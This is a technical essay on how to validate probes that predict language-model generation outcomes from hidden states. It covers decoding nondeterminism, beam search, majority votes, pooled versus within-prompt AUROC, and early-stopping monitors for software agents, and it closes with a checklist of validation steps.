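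Runs of the same model can produce different completions even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports 80 different completions from asking a large Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 began giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

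The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ as 0.1. The order in which a graphics processor adds numbers depends on how many requests it handles at once, which depends on how busy the server is. When the researchers used software that adds in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

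In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) traced the changed tokens to near-ties. They ran a small Qwen model in a 16-bit number format on 32,640 token positions, first one text at a time and then in batches of 32. The most probable token changed at 62 positions. At all 62, the gap between the top two logits was below 0.05, so the top token was at most about 5% more probable than the runner-up. Only 4.3% of all positions had a gap that small.

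Sixty-two changes is a rate of 0.19% per token, but at that rate a 300-token answer has a 43% chance of containing at least one. In a test on school mathematics problems, 53.8% of outputs differed between the two batch sizes. Fine-tuning the model to widen the gaps lowered this to 38.1%, but it also reduced accuracy somewhat. It also means the experimenter is no longer probing the original model.

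A changed token doesn't always change the label. Both versions of Feynman's birthplace, for example, are correct. But Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* that accuracy can change too. They ran four models greedily in 12 hardware configurations that differed in processor type, number of processors and batch size. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, one reasoning model's accuracy on a 30-problem competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across configurations. On a set of 500 problems, it was 1.04 points. In one case where two runs diverged, the leading words had probabilities of 46.65% and 46.64%.

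These figures understate the problem for a probe, because labels that flip from right to wrong cancel out those that flip the other way. Labels for output length can be even less stable. On the competition problems, the length of the same reasoning model's answers to a single problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens, compared with 211 for a model from the same family without long reasoning.

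Switching to 32-bit numbers removed almost all of this variation. The serving program SGLang has a deterministic mode that is about 34% slower on average, according to its developer LMSYS in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). The labels and hidden states also have to be produced in the same number format. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows that two 16-bit formats can give different greedy outputs on identical hardware. If an experimenter generates labels in one format and saves hidden states in the other, some labels will belong to a slightly different policy.

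A reproducibility check at only one text length or batch size can miss changes caused by batching. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that, for one model, batching changed the logit gaps at more than half of all positions in 256-token texts but at none in 512-token texts. In an example from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one Qwen3-8B output changed at token 58 in a batch of 8, but not in batches of 32 or 128. It is safer to label the test prefixes under several batch sizes and report how often the labels disagree.

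Deterministic software makes a greedy label reproducible, but not necessarily predictable. When the top tokens are nearly tied, the label still depends on rounding, which a probe is unlikely to capture.

### Predicting a long computation

Greedy labels can be hard to predict even without near-ties. The network computes each token in a separate pass that requires the previous token. The hidden state at the prefix comes from the passes completed so far, while the label may depend on thousands more. If a prompt asks for 20 steps of arithmetic, greedy decoding may always lead to the same answer, even though the network has not yet computed that answer in any form when the probe reads the hidden state.

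On ordinary text, the probes in *Where's the Plan?* predicted the greedily chosen token eight positions ahead no better than word frequencies did. Greedy decoding adds no sampling noise to the labels, so noise can't explain the failure. Too little training data might explain it, since a probe of this form on Gemma-3-27B has about 1.4 billion weights and the training set had only 1,000 passages.

Yet the same kind of probe did much better on rhyming couplets, also with 1,000 training examples. It read the hidden state at the line break and predicted the word ending the second line, about eight tokens later. The first line restricts that word to a few rhymes, however the model completes the rest of the line. Under sampling, a probe that predicts the rhyme might therefore do nearly as well, while one that predicts the exact word would probably do worse. The paper took its probe labels only from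 greedy completions, so it doesn't test this.

The researchers also tested whether the models rely on this information. They replaced the hidden state at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme, then sampled 20 completions for each of five prompt pairs. At the most effective layer, 63% of Gemma-3-27B's completions switched to the new rhyme, but almost none of Qwen3-32B's or Llama-3.1-70B's did.

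The probe results and the replacement results therefore describe different policies. This mismatch is unlikely to explain the near-zero effect in Qwen and Llama, because replacing the hidden state at the rhyme word itself redirected most of their completions under the same kind of sampling.

### Beam-search labels

*From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) explains that greedy decoding and beam search are both approximate ways to find the most probable output. A beam-search label is the property of the output that beam search returns, so it depends on comparisons between continuations that the network computes only after the prefix.

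At the toy prefix, a beam of width two gives the label 1, because B's best continuation has a total probability of 0.36, against 0.20 for A's. If the probability of that continuation after B were 0.45 instead of 0.9, its total would be 0.18, beam search would choose A's continuation, and the label would be 0.

The next-token probabilities at the prefix are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 in both versions. A network that computed only those three numbers at that point, and nothing about later tokens, would still produce the correct beam-search output, because beam search extends several candidates and compares their scores. So if a probe can't decode the label from the hidden state, the model may still compute something about later tokens. If the probe succeeds, the hidden state contains some information about later steps, or about something that usually accompanies them, such as the type of prompt.

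Prefixes cut from the winning outputs of a beam search run from the prompt are a selected sample. In the toy generator, the winning output always begins with B, so the dataset would contain no prefix that begins with A or C. Across many prompts, B would appear only where its later continuations were probable enough for the output to win. A probe trained on these prefixes would learn what follows B only in those cases, and its predictions could be badly wrong when a sampled run draws B.

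To avoid this, the experimenter should choose prefixes without looking at what follows them and restart the search from each one. Even if a prefix comes from the original winning output, the restarted search may return a different ending, because every place in the beam now goes to a continuation of that prefix. In the original search, outputs with other beginnings took some of those places.

### When the most probable output is empty

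A wider beam can change the label, not just improve it. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) developed an exact search for the most probable output and applied it to 2,169 sentences for English-to-German translation. Every added token lowers an output's probability, so the search can abandon a partial translation once it is less probable than the best complete one found so far.

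| Search | Missed the most probable output | Empty translations | Translation quality (BLEU, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam of width 10 | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Ordinary beam search worked well only because it missed these empty outputs. A probe trained to predict the quality of exact-search translations would therefore mostly learn to predict which sentences have an empty output.

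Exact search can return an empty output even when that output is very unlikely. If a good translation has 20 tokens and each has probability 0.7, its probability is about 0.0008. An empty output with probability 0.001 would rank higher, although sampling would produce it only once in a thousand runs. This failure would completely determine the exact-search label but barely change the expected outcome.

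Researchers disagree about how much flaws in the model explain why its most probable output can be bad. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) partly attributes the problem to label smoothing, a training technique that lowers the model's confidence in every correct token. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) argues that even a perfectly trained model can have a bad most probable output. Suppose a scientific paper has $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts, and a tiny share of the training data contains one of 10 bad outputs instead. If that share exceeds $7.9 \times 10^{-30}$, a bad output becomes the most probable one.

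The two explanations are compatible, and the second applies to text generators in general. Yoshida and colleagues found that the language model LLaMA-7B's most probable output was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. For two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, the shares were 16% and 7.7%.

Many beam-search programs counter the preference for short outputs by dividing each output's log probability by its length, which changes which output the search selects. On a subset of the translation test, this correction raised the quality score of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4. A report on a beam-search probe should therefore state the beam width and any length correction.

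### Majority votes

A majority vote looks like a deterministic rule, but its label is still random, because another set of draws can elect another answer.

Suppose the toy prefix's endings give only two answers, "yes" for the ending that has the property and "no" for the others. A vote of five completions then returns "yes" if at least three have the property, which happens with probability 0.25. If every ending gives a different answer instead, the ending with the property can win with only two votes. It wins with probability 0.49 if we count C as a single ending and break ties at random.

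In the yes-or-no case, the best possible accuracy for predicting the vote's result is 75%, compared with 64% for a single completion. With six different answers, the best possible accuracy is only 51%, so voting makes the label less predictable. Larger votes are generally more predictable. A yes-or-no vote over 25 completions returns "yes" only 7% of the time, so the best possible accuracy is 93%. But even a large vote remains uncertain when the leading answers are nearly tied.

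One vote per prompt is enough to train a probe to predict the chance that the vote is correct, just as one rollout per prompt is enough to train a probe to predict the success rate. Measuring the ceiling takes more completions. With 50 rollouts per prompt, an experimenter can draw many groups of five and count how often the vote is correct.

### Four targets for the same prompts

Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes to predict not only the average success rate but also whether the greedy answer is correct, whether a majority vote of five is correct and, for programming tasks, whether any of five attempts succeeds. For mathematics, they report AUROCs averaged over three test sets.

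| Model | Greedy answer | Majority vote of five |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.68 | 0.85 |

The researchers conclude that greedy outcomes are generally easier to predict, probably because deterministic generation removes noise from the labels. This is plausible in theory, but only the first model's results support it, and most of the difference in those results comes from one small test set. On AIME-2025, which has 30 questions, the AUROC was 0.911 for greedy answers and 0.712 for votes, which accounts for about 0.07 of the 0.08 difference between the averages. On MATH, which has 5,000 test questions, the AUROCs were 0.837 and 0.838.

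The model solved two of the 30 questions with greedy decoding and five by vote. The greedy results therefore give only 56 pairs of one solved and one unsolved question, and an AUROC of 0.911 means the probe ordered 51 of them correctly. Moving one of the two solved questions from the top of the ranking to the middle would lower the score by 0.25.

The reversed order for Qwen2.5-1.5B is no more reliable. That model solved none of the 30 questions with greedy decoding, so the AUROC there is undefined, and it solved only one by vote. The MATH results suggest that greedy answers and votes of five are about equally predictable for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

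Neither AUROC can be compared with the rank correlation for the average success rate. If success rates were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a probe that predicted them perfectly would have a rank correlation of 1 with the true rates but an AUROC of only 0.833 on single runs.

For programming tasks, the any-of-five probes had AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.90 on two Qwen coding models. A predictor based on the words in the task reached 0.86 and 0.84, so the hidden states added only a little. On a third model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the word-based predictor did slightly better than the probe, at 0.83 against 0.81.

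#### Scores and reasoning effort

The average AUROC for majority votes on mathematics fell from 0.78 to 0.70 to 0.64 as GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort increased from low to medium to high. Lugoloobi and colleagues take this as evidence that longer reasoning makes success harder to predict from the hidden state before the answer begins.

The results on individual test sets are mixed here too. For probes trained and tested on MATH, the AUROC rose slightly, from 0.845 to 0.860. On the 30 AIME questions it fell from 0.778 to 0.286, but the model failed only two of them at high effort, so the below-chance score means very little.

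The fall in rank correlation from 0.58 to 0.40 is stronger evidence, because it is based on 2,975 questions from the AMC, a school mathematics competition. The model's accuracy on those questions rose from 60% to 84%.

Even this result doesn't show that the hidden states lost information about a fixed target. As accuracy rises, more questions have success rates close to 1, and five rollouts are too few to measure the small differences between them. The prompt also sets GPT-OSS's effort level, so the hidden states changed along with the policy. A separate ceiling for each effort level would show how much of the fall reflects a less predictable target.

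The researchers also tried a small neural network in place of the linear probe. At high effort, it predicted majority votes with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.64 for the linear probe, and they suggest that the information remains in a non-linear form. But on AMC success rates, the network's rank correlation was 0.11, compared with 0.40 for the linear probe. The improvement on votes may therefore be partly due to the small test set included in the average.

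#### The claim of stability across temperatures

Lugoloobi and colleagues write that prediction "remains stable across sampling temperatures and majority voting thresholds". Their generation settings list one temperature per model or model family: 1.0 for GPT-OSS-20B, 0.6 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 0.7 for the Qwen mathematics models and 0.2 for the Qwen coding models. Every majority vote uses five samples.

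Each model was sampled at only one temperature, so the effect of temperature can't be separated from differences between models. The results show that probes can work for several models at their usual settings. To support the claim of stability, the researchers would have to sample one model at several temperatures and score the same probe on each set of labels.

### Testing a probe under other settings

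An experimenter can run this test for any group of decoding settings by saving the hidden states once, completing the same prefixes under every setting, training one probe per setting, and scoring every probe against every set of labels. Each set of labels also needs its own ceiling.

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of four kinds of prefix: the toy prefix, the prefix from the temperature example, an easy prefix and a hard one. The prefix from the temperature example has four possible endings, and the good one is the most probable, at 0.34.

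| Prefix | Success rate at T = 1 | Greedy outcome | Outcome with a beam of width two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy prefix | 0.36 | 0 | 1 |
| Good ending with probability 0.34 | 0.34 | 1 | 1 |
| Easy prefix | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| Hard prefix | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

If each probe predicts its own target perfectly, the AUROCs are as follows.

| Probe trained for | Sampled outcomes at T = 1 | Greedy outcomes | Beam-search outcomes |
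|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling at T = 1 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Greedy decoding | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Beam of width two | 0.69 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Ceiling | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The probe trained for sampling reaches the ceiling on sampled outcomes, where it scores 0.83, and on beam search, where it scores higher. On greedy outcomes it scores 0.75, far below the ceiling, because it ranks the toy prefix just above a prefix that greedy decoding always completes successfully. Without the ceilings, the scores of 0.75 and 0.83 would suggest that the probe transfers about equally well to greedy decoding and to new samples.

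AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, so it can't show that a new setting has halved every success rate. A second table with squared errors would show this, and a small set of labels from the new setting may be enough to rescale the predictions.

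## Checking what a high score comes from

A probe can have a high AUROC on realized outcomes even if its predictions contain no information about the run in progress. Prompts differ in difficulty, and most failures come from the hard ones. A probe that only recognizes hard prompts will therefore rank most failed runs below most successful ones. But it gives the same prediction to every run of a prompt, so it can't be used to decide which of those runs to stop.

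### Three sources of variance

Outcomes vary for three reasons. Prompts have different success rates, runs of the same prompt have different prospects by the time the probe reads them, and random draws after that point decide the rest. If $x$ is the prompt and $s$ is the prefix at which the probe reads the run,

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x]) + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(V(s) \mid x)] + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid s)]$$

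The formula comes from applying the law of total variance twice. Wang's *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates differences between questions from variation among a model's answers to one question. The reinforcement learning paper *EasyPPO* (2026) then splits the variation within a prompt into differences between prefixes and the variation that remains once the prefix is fixed. For a yes-or-no outcome, as in *MMR1* (2025), the remaining variation is the average of $p(1-p)$ over prefixes, where $p$ is the probability of a yes given the prefix.

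Suppose a dataset has two equally common prompts. One is the toy prefix, whose first token nearly determines the outcome. The other succeeds 90% of the time regardless of the first token. The probe reads the hidden state after the first token.

| Source of variance | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two prompts | 0.073 | 31% |
| Differences between runs of a prompt after the first token | 0.097 | 42% |
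| Chance after the first token | 0.063 | 27% |

A probe on the prompt alone can explain at most 31% of the variance, and a probe one token later can explain up to 73%. If the later probe explains only 31%, it may have learned only to identify the prompt. As a run continues, variance moves from the last row to the middle one, but the first row stays the same.

An experimenter can estimate all three amounts for a yes-or-no property by counting how often two runs disagree. In this example, two runs of independently chosen prompts disagree 46.6% of the time, two runs of the same prompt 32.0%, and two rollouts from the same prefix 12.6%. Half the difference between the first and second rates gives the first row, half the difference between the second and third gives the second row, and half the third rate gives the third row.

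### Pooled and within-prompt AUROC

Pooled AUROC compares every failed run with every successful one, whatever their prompts. If a share $w$ of these pairs consists of two runs of the same prompt, then

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{between}}$$

In the earlier example from Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, one software task was solved in nine of ten runs and another in one of ten, so 18 of the 100 failure-success pairs compare runs of the same task. The predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate ties on these 18 pairs, which scores 0.5, and it scores 0.988 on the other 82. The formula therefore gives 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90.

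With 500 such tasks instead of two, only 0.07% of the pairs would lie within a task. A second predictor that also broke all those ties correctly would gain less than 0.0004 in pooled AUROC, even though it could tell every failed run of a task from every successful one. With one run per prompt, $w$ is zero. Bulut (2026) points out in *It's the Problem, Not the Path* that a pooled AUROC from such a dataset, however high, can't by itself show that a probe has information about individual runs.

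Experimenters often measure a task's difficulty by the success rate of its other runs, to keep a run's own outcome out of its prediction. This gives failed runs higher predictions than successful runs of the same task, so the within-task AUROC is always 0. For the task solved nine times out of ten, each successful run gets 8/9 and the failed run gets 9/9. The right baseline without run-level information gives all runs of a task the same score, which yields a within-task AUROC of 0.5.

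### Repeated attempts by software agents

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured both kinds of AUROC on four public collections in which agents attempted the same tasks several times. In more than 99.93% of the pairs used to compute the pooled scores, the two attempts were at different tasks or by different models.

The table shows three of the collections. The "difficulty oracle" predicts each run's outcome from the failure rate of the same model's other runs on that task. The other predictor uses only the early part of the current run, including its message lengths, errors, tool choices and wording.

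| Collection | Runs | Difficulty oracle, pooled | Early part of the run, pooled | Early part of the run, within task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, three Llama models | 80,036 | 0.945 | 0.64–0.75 | 0.52–0.65 |
| SWE-rebench, one Qwen model | 67,074 | 0.974 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.49–0.50 |
| LiveClawBench, 17 models | 6,834 | 0.894 | 0.73–0.75 | 0.50–0.54 |

The oracle gives every run of a task the same score, so its within-task AUROC is exactly 0.500. An experimenter who saw only the pooled scores would still prefer the oracle to every predictor that observes the run.

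The oracle needs earlier attempts at the same task, but cruder information can also predict well. On LiveClawBench, predicting from a task's subject area and the difficulty level the benchmark's designers assigned it gave a pooled AUROC of 0.826, which was also better than observing the run. Predicting only from which of the 17 models was acting gave 0.568, so most of the predictable difference came from the tasks.

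Published monitoring systems had the same weakness. One, EarlyEval, reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on SWE-rebench before the agent had done anything. Its within-task AUROC was necessarily 0.500 at that point, and between 0.49 and 0.52 after one step.

In some collections, information about individual runs appeared after more turns. Among SWE-agent runs that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Failures were also easier to detect in weaker models. On LiveClawBench, the within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest, but the models differ in more than capability.

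### The hidden-state results

A model's hidden states could contain information that its visible behaviour doesn't show. To test this, the researchers trained the hidden-state probes described earlier on the fourth collection, in which two open models each attempted 500 software tasks ten times. The average within-task AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2 and 0.509 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Only one Qwen configuration, at 0.551, remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

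The probes extracted other information from the hidden states well, identifying the software repository with an AUROC of up to 1.00 and predicting length with an $R^2$ of up to 0.98. For Laguna, a baseline that used only the token position, its logarithm and the number of turns exceeded the best probe's pooled AUROC by 0.03 to 0.09 at all four checkpoints. This baseline performed at chance within tasks.

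A probe can score near 0.5 even when a weak signal exists. After the researchers excluded runs longer than 16,000 tokens, 142 of Laguna's tasks had both a success and a failure, which gives a standard error of 0.019. An experiment of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a true AUROC of 0.554. The results make strong early signals unlikely, but a true AUROC such as 0.53 remains possible, and the excluded long runs might behave differently.

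Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also give the standard deviation of the within-prompt AUROC for a predictor with no information about individual runs:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sqrt{\frac{1}{12}\sum_u m_u\,(n_u + 1)}$$

Here $n_u$ is the number of attempts at prompt $u$, $m_u$ is the number of failure-success pairs among them, and $M$ is the total number of these pairs across all prompts. By this formula, an experiment needs about 115 prompts with five successes and five failures each to have an 80% chance of detecting a true AUROC of 0.55, but about 320 if every prompt has nine of one outcome and one of the other.

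The low within-task scores also can't show whether the probes missed information or the outcomes were still undecided after so few turns. Distinguishing the two would require rollouts from the middle of each run, but the collection has repeated attempts only from the start of each task.

### When stopping a run pays

Information about tasks is still useful for deciding where to spend compute. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under fixed token budgets and counted how many different tasks each policy solved. With two million tokens, a policy that chose tasks by their estimated success rate and cost solved 162 of Qwen's tasks. Taking the tasks in turn solved 53, and a policy that knew every task's true success rate solved 173. (The policies that considered cost also knew each task's average token cost from the recorded runs, which a new deployment would not.)

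Information about runs was much less useful. On Laguna's tasks, the researchers let a monitor stop runs after five turns and gave the saved tokens to other attempts. Adding this monitor to the task-choosing policy reduced the number of solved tasks by 0.6 to 4.2, depending on the budget, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

The researchers then simulated monitors of varying quality. With a budget of 10 million tokens, early stopping began to help when the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84. With 5 million, the threshold was about 0.93. The early monitors they had measured scored between 0.50 and 0.55. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor didn't help at budgets from 2 to 10 million tokens. These thresholds are specific to the tasks and budgets in the replay, but they show that a monitor can be clearly better than chance and still not be worth using. Stopping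 a run that would have succeeded loses a solution as well as the tokens already spent.

### The same problem in reasoning traces

David found that a probe could predict correctness after four tokens with an AUROC of 0.84, but the data had only one greedy solution per problem, so all the variance was between problems. Bulut tested whether a similar probe can distinguish correct from incorrect solutions to the same problem, using a public collection of solutions by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. The collection has 256 sampled solutions to each of 128 MATH problems.

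The pooled AUROC after four tokens was 0.849, close to David's. Bulut also tested the same probe within each of the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures. Its AUROC there was 0.496, with a 95% interval from 0.466 to 0.527, and it stayed near chance at all ten points, up to 512 tokens. Ranking solutions by the success rate of the other 255 attempts at the same problem gave a pooled AUROC of 0.981. The probe had therefore learned something about which problems were hard, but far less than one could learn from repeated attempts.

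The pooled score also fell as the solutions grew longer, reaching 0.586 after 16 tokens. The probe read only the latest four tokens, and Bulut suggests that their hidden states lose information about the problem as generation continues.

Bulut also found some information about individual runs. He trained a new probe after subtracting each problem's average hidden state, so that it could not use differences between problems. Its within-problem AUROC was 0.556 after 32 tokens. Separate probes for each problem did much better on three of the 22 problems, with AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.92 after four tokens. These three had only 84 of the 2,178 failures, so they barely affected the average, which gives more weight to problems with more failures. In two of them, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning.

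This experiment isn't an exact repeat of David's, which used another model and no sampling. Bulut also extracted the hidden states from a compressed 4-bit copy of the model, whose most probable token matched the recorded token 90.6% of the time. The conversion may have lost some run-level information.

Problem difficulty can produce high scores in much larger datasets too. Bulut predicted the outcome of each of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 solutions from the other attempts at the same problem. The pooled AUROC was 0.873, even though 92% of the problems had only one other attempt.

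Probes can score above chance within a prompt. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe scored ten sampled answers to each question. Its AUROC was 0.948 over all samples and 0.743 within 266 trivia questions that had both correct and incorrect answers. A simpler method, counting how often each answer occurred among the ten, reached 0.706 within questions, which is most of the probe's gain over chance.

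### When the pooled score is the right one

If the target is the expected outcome for each prompt, as it is when choosing which model should answer a question, the probe should predict differences between prompts. The within-prompt AUROC is then irrelevant. It is always 0.5 for a probe that reads only the prompt, because such a probe gives every completion of a prompt the same score.

In *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2-Audio, a model that answers questions about recordings, 235 questions that the recordings did not answer. The target was the share of ten sampled responses in which the model made up an answer instead of declining. For 92% of the questions, the model either made up an answer all ten times or declined all ten times, so there was little variation between responses to predict.

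A probe at the end of the prompt had an AUROC of 0.773. A method that measured disagreement among the ten responses scored 0.506, because the model usually made up an answer consistently. The 0.773 is probably somewhat too high, because it is the best of 16 probe configurations and the smaller class had only 25 questions. But the pooled comparison suits the purpose of deciding before generation whether the model should answer.

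Restricting the test to unanswerable questions made it more demanding. If the researchers had included answerable ones, a probe could have scored well by detecting whether a question was answerable.

### An untrained molecule generator

Molecule generators that start every run from an empty graph have no easy or hard prompts. Probes trained on their hidden states can still get high scores for the wrong reason, because those states encode the molecule built so far.

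A S and colleagues probed SynFlowNet, a flow network that assembles molecules from purchasable materials using known chemical reactions. They saved one hidden state for each of 32,054 molecules and labelled each state with eleven properties of its molecule, not of a later completion. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the hidden states predict the final molecule.

The probes passed several checks. With shuffled labels, the AUROCs for yes-or-no properties fell to between 0.49 and 0.52. Testing only on molecules whose core structure was absent from training changed the drug-likeness score by just 0.001. On a random split, a baseline of atom counts and structural fingerprints had scored higher than the hidden states, but on this harder split its $R^2$ for drug-likeness fell from 0.612 to 0.568, below theirs.

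Only the comparison with an untrained network, described earlier, changed the conclusion. Training helped most on flexibility, by 0.036. The researchers tested only one random initialization and only the random split, but differences this small are no reason to credit training with the probes' success.

To test whether a probe can predict a property of the final molecule, an experimenter could stop the trained generator partway, let it finish each molecule, and label the partial structure with the finished molecule's property. The experimenter would still need to compare this probe with one trained on an untrained network's hidden states, because a large partial molecule usually becomes a large finished one, and even an untrained network's hidden state contains the current size. Both probes would need the same labels, from the trained generator's completions, so that only the hidden states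 differ.

### The checks in order

1. Split the data by prompt, and keep prompts with shared source material together. Otherwise a probe can succeed by recognizing examples from training. Nesterenko and colleagues report an AUROC near 1.0 when questions about the same passage appeared on both sides of the split, and about chance when they didn't, although their best configuration still reached 0.773. Holding out whole subject areas is stricter. Fomin, David and LeVi, in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, could identify a prompt's domain from a Llama model's hidden states with an AUROC of 0.999. Their best probe for the model's future behaviour reached 0.801, and training on one domain didn't help on another in five of six cases.

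2. Train simple predictors on the text and its length. If they match the probe, the score gives no evidence that the hidden state adds anything useful. Subhnil and colleagues' text baseline, for example, came within a few points of their correctness probe. This check is also necessary within prompts. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a hidden-state probe ordered 74% of 73 pairs of answers to the same question correctly, but a predictor based on the words in the same 48 tokens got 75%.

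3. Probe an untrained network with the same architecture. A similar score means that the input and the architecture already provide the information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a probe could predict the sentiment of film reviews with better than chance accuracy from a completely random language model. It recommends using such networks, rather than chance, as the comparison. Randomizing only some layers, or probing partly trained versions, can help locate where the information comes from.

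4. Shuffle the labels and retrain. A score above chance then suggests leaked data or a programming error. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), shuffling reduced accuracy on a three-way task to 0.332, as it should. When many rows share one run's label, they should also share its shuffled label. Shuffling each row separately would hide a leak, because memorizing one row would no longer help predict the others. A probe that has learned only difficulty also falls to chance in this test. Shuffling outcomes only among runs of the same prompt exposes it, because its pooled score will hardly change.

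5. Calculate within-prompt AUROC if the probe is supposed to judge individual runs. A score near 0.5 next to a high pooled score means that the probe mostly ranks prompts. Only prompts with both outcomes count, so this takes enough attempts. A prompt with a 90% success rate produces both outcomes 65% of the time in ten attempts, but only 27% of the time in three. Scores for individual prompts are worth reporting too, since an average can hide a few prompts on which the probe works well.

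6. Compare predicted probabilities with measured success rates. This reveals a probe that orders cases correctly but whose numbers are wrong. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) makes the comparison using the success rates of final rollouts and finds its probe reasonably calibrated. Squared error is useful here as well. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues added the current run to a predictor based on earlier attempts, the pooled AUROC rose from 0.894 to 0.923, but the squared error stayed at 0.103.

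7. Read the hidden state after a fixed number of tokens or turns, not at a fraction of the finished run. Reading a run at its 25% point on turn 5 reveals that it will end on turn 20, which nobody could know at the time. In a test of one published monitor, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.630 at the 25% point and 0.566 at a fixed turn with a similar amount of text. Final length alone gave 0.614. Fixed checkpoints have their own problem, because short runs have already ended by the later ones. Comparisons across checkpoints should therefore use only runs that reach all of them.
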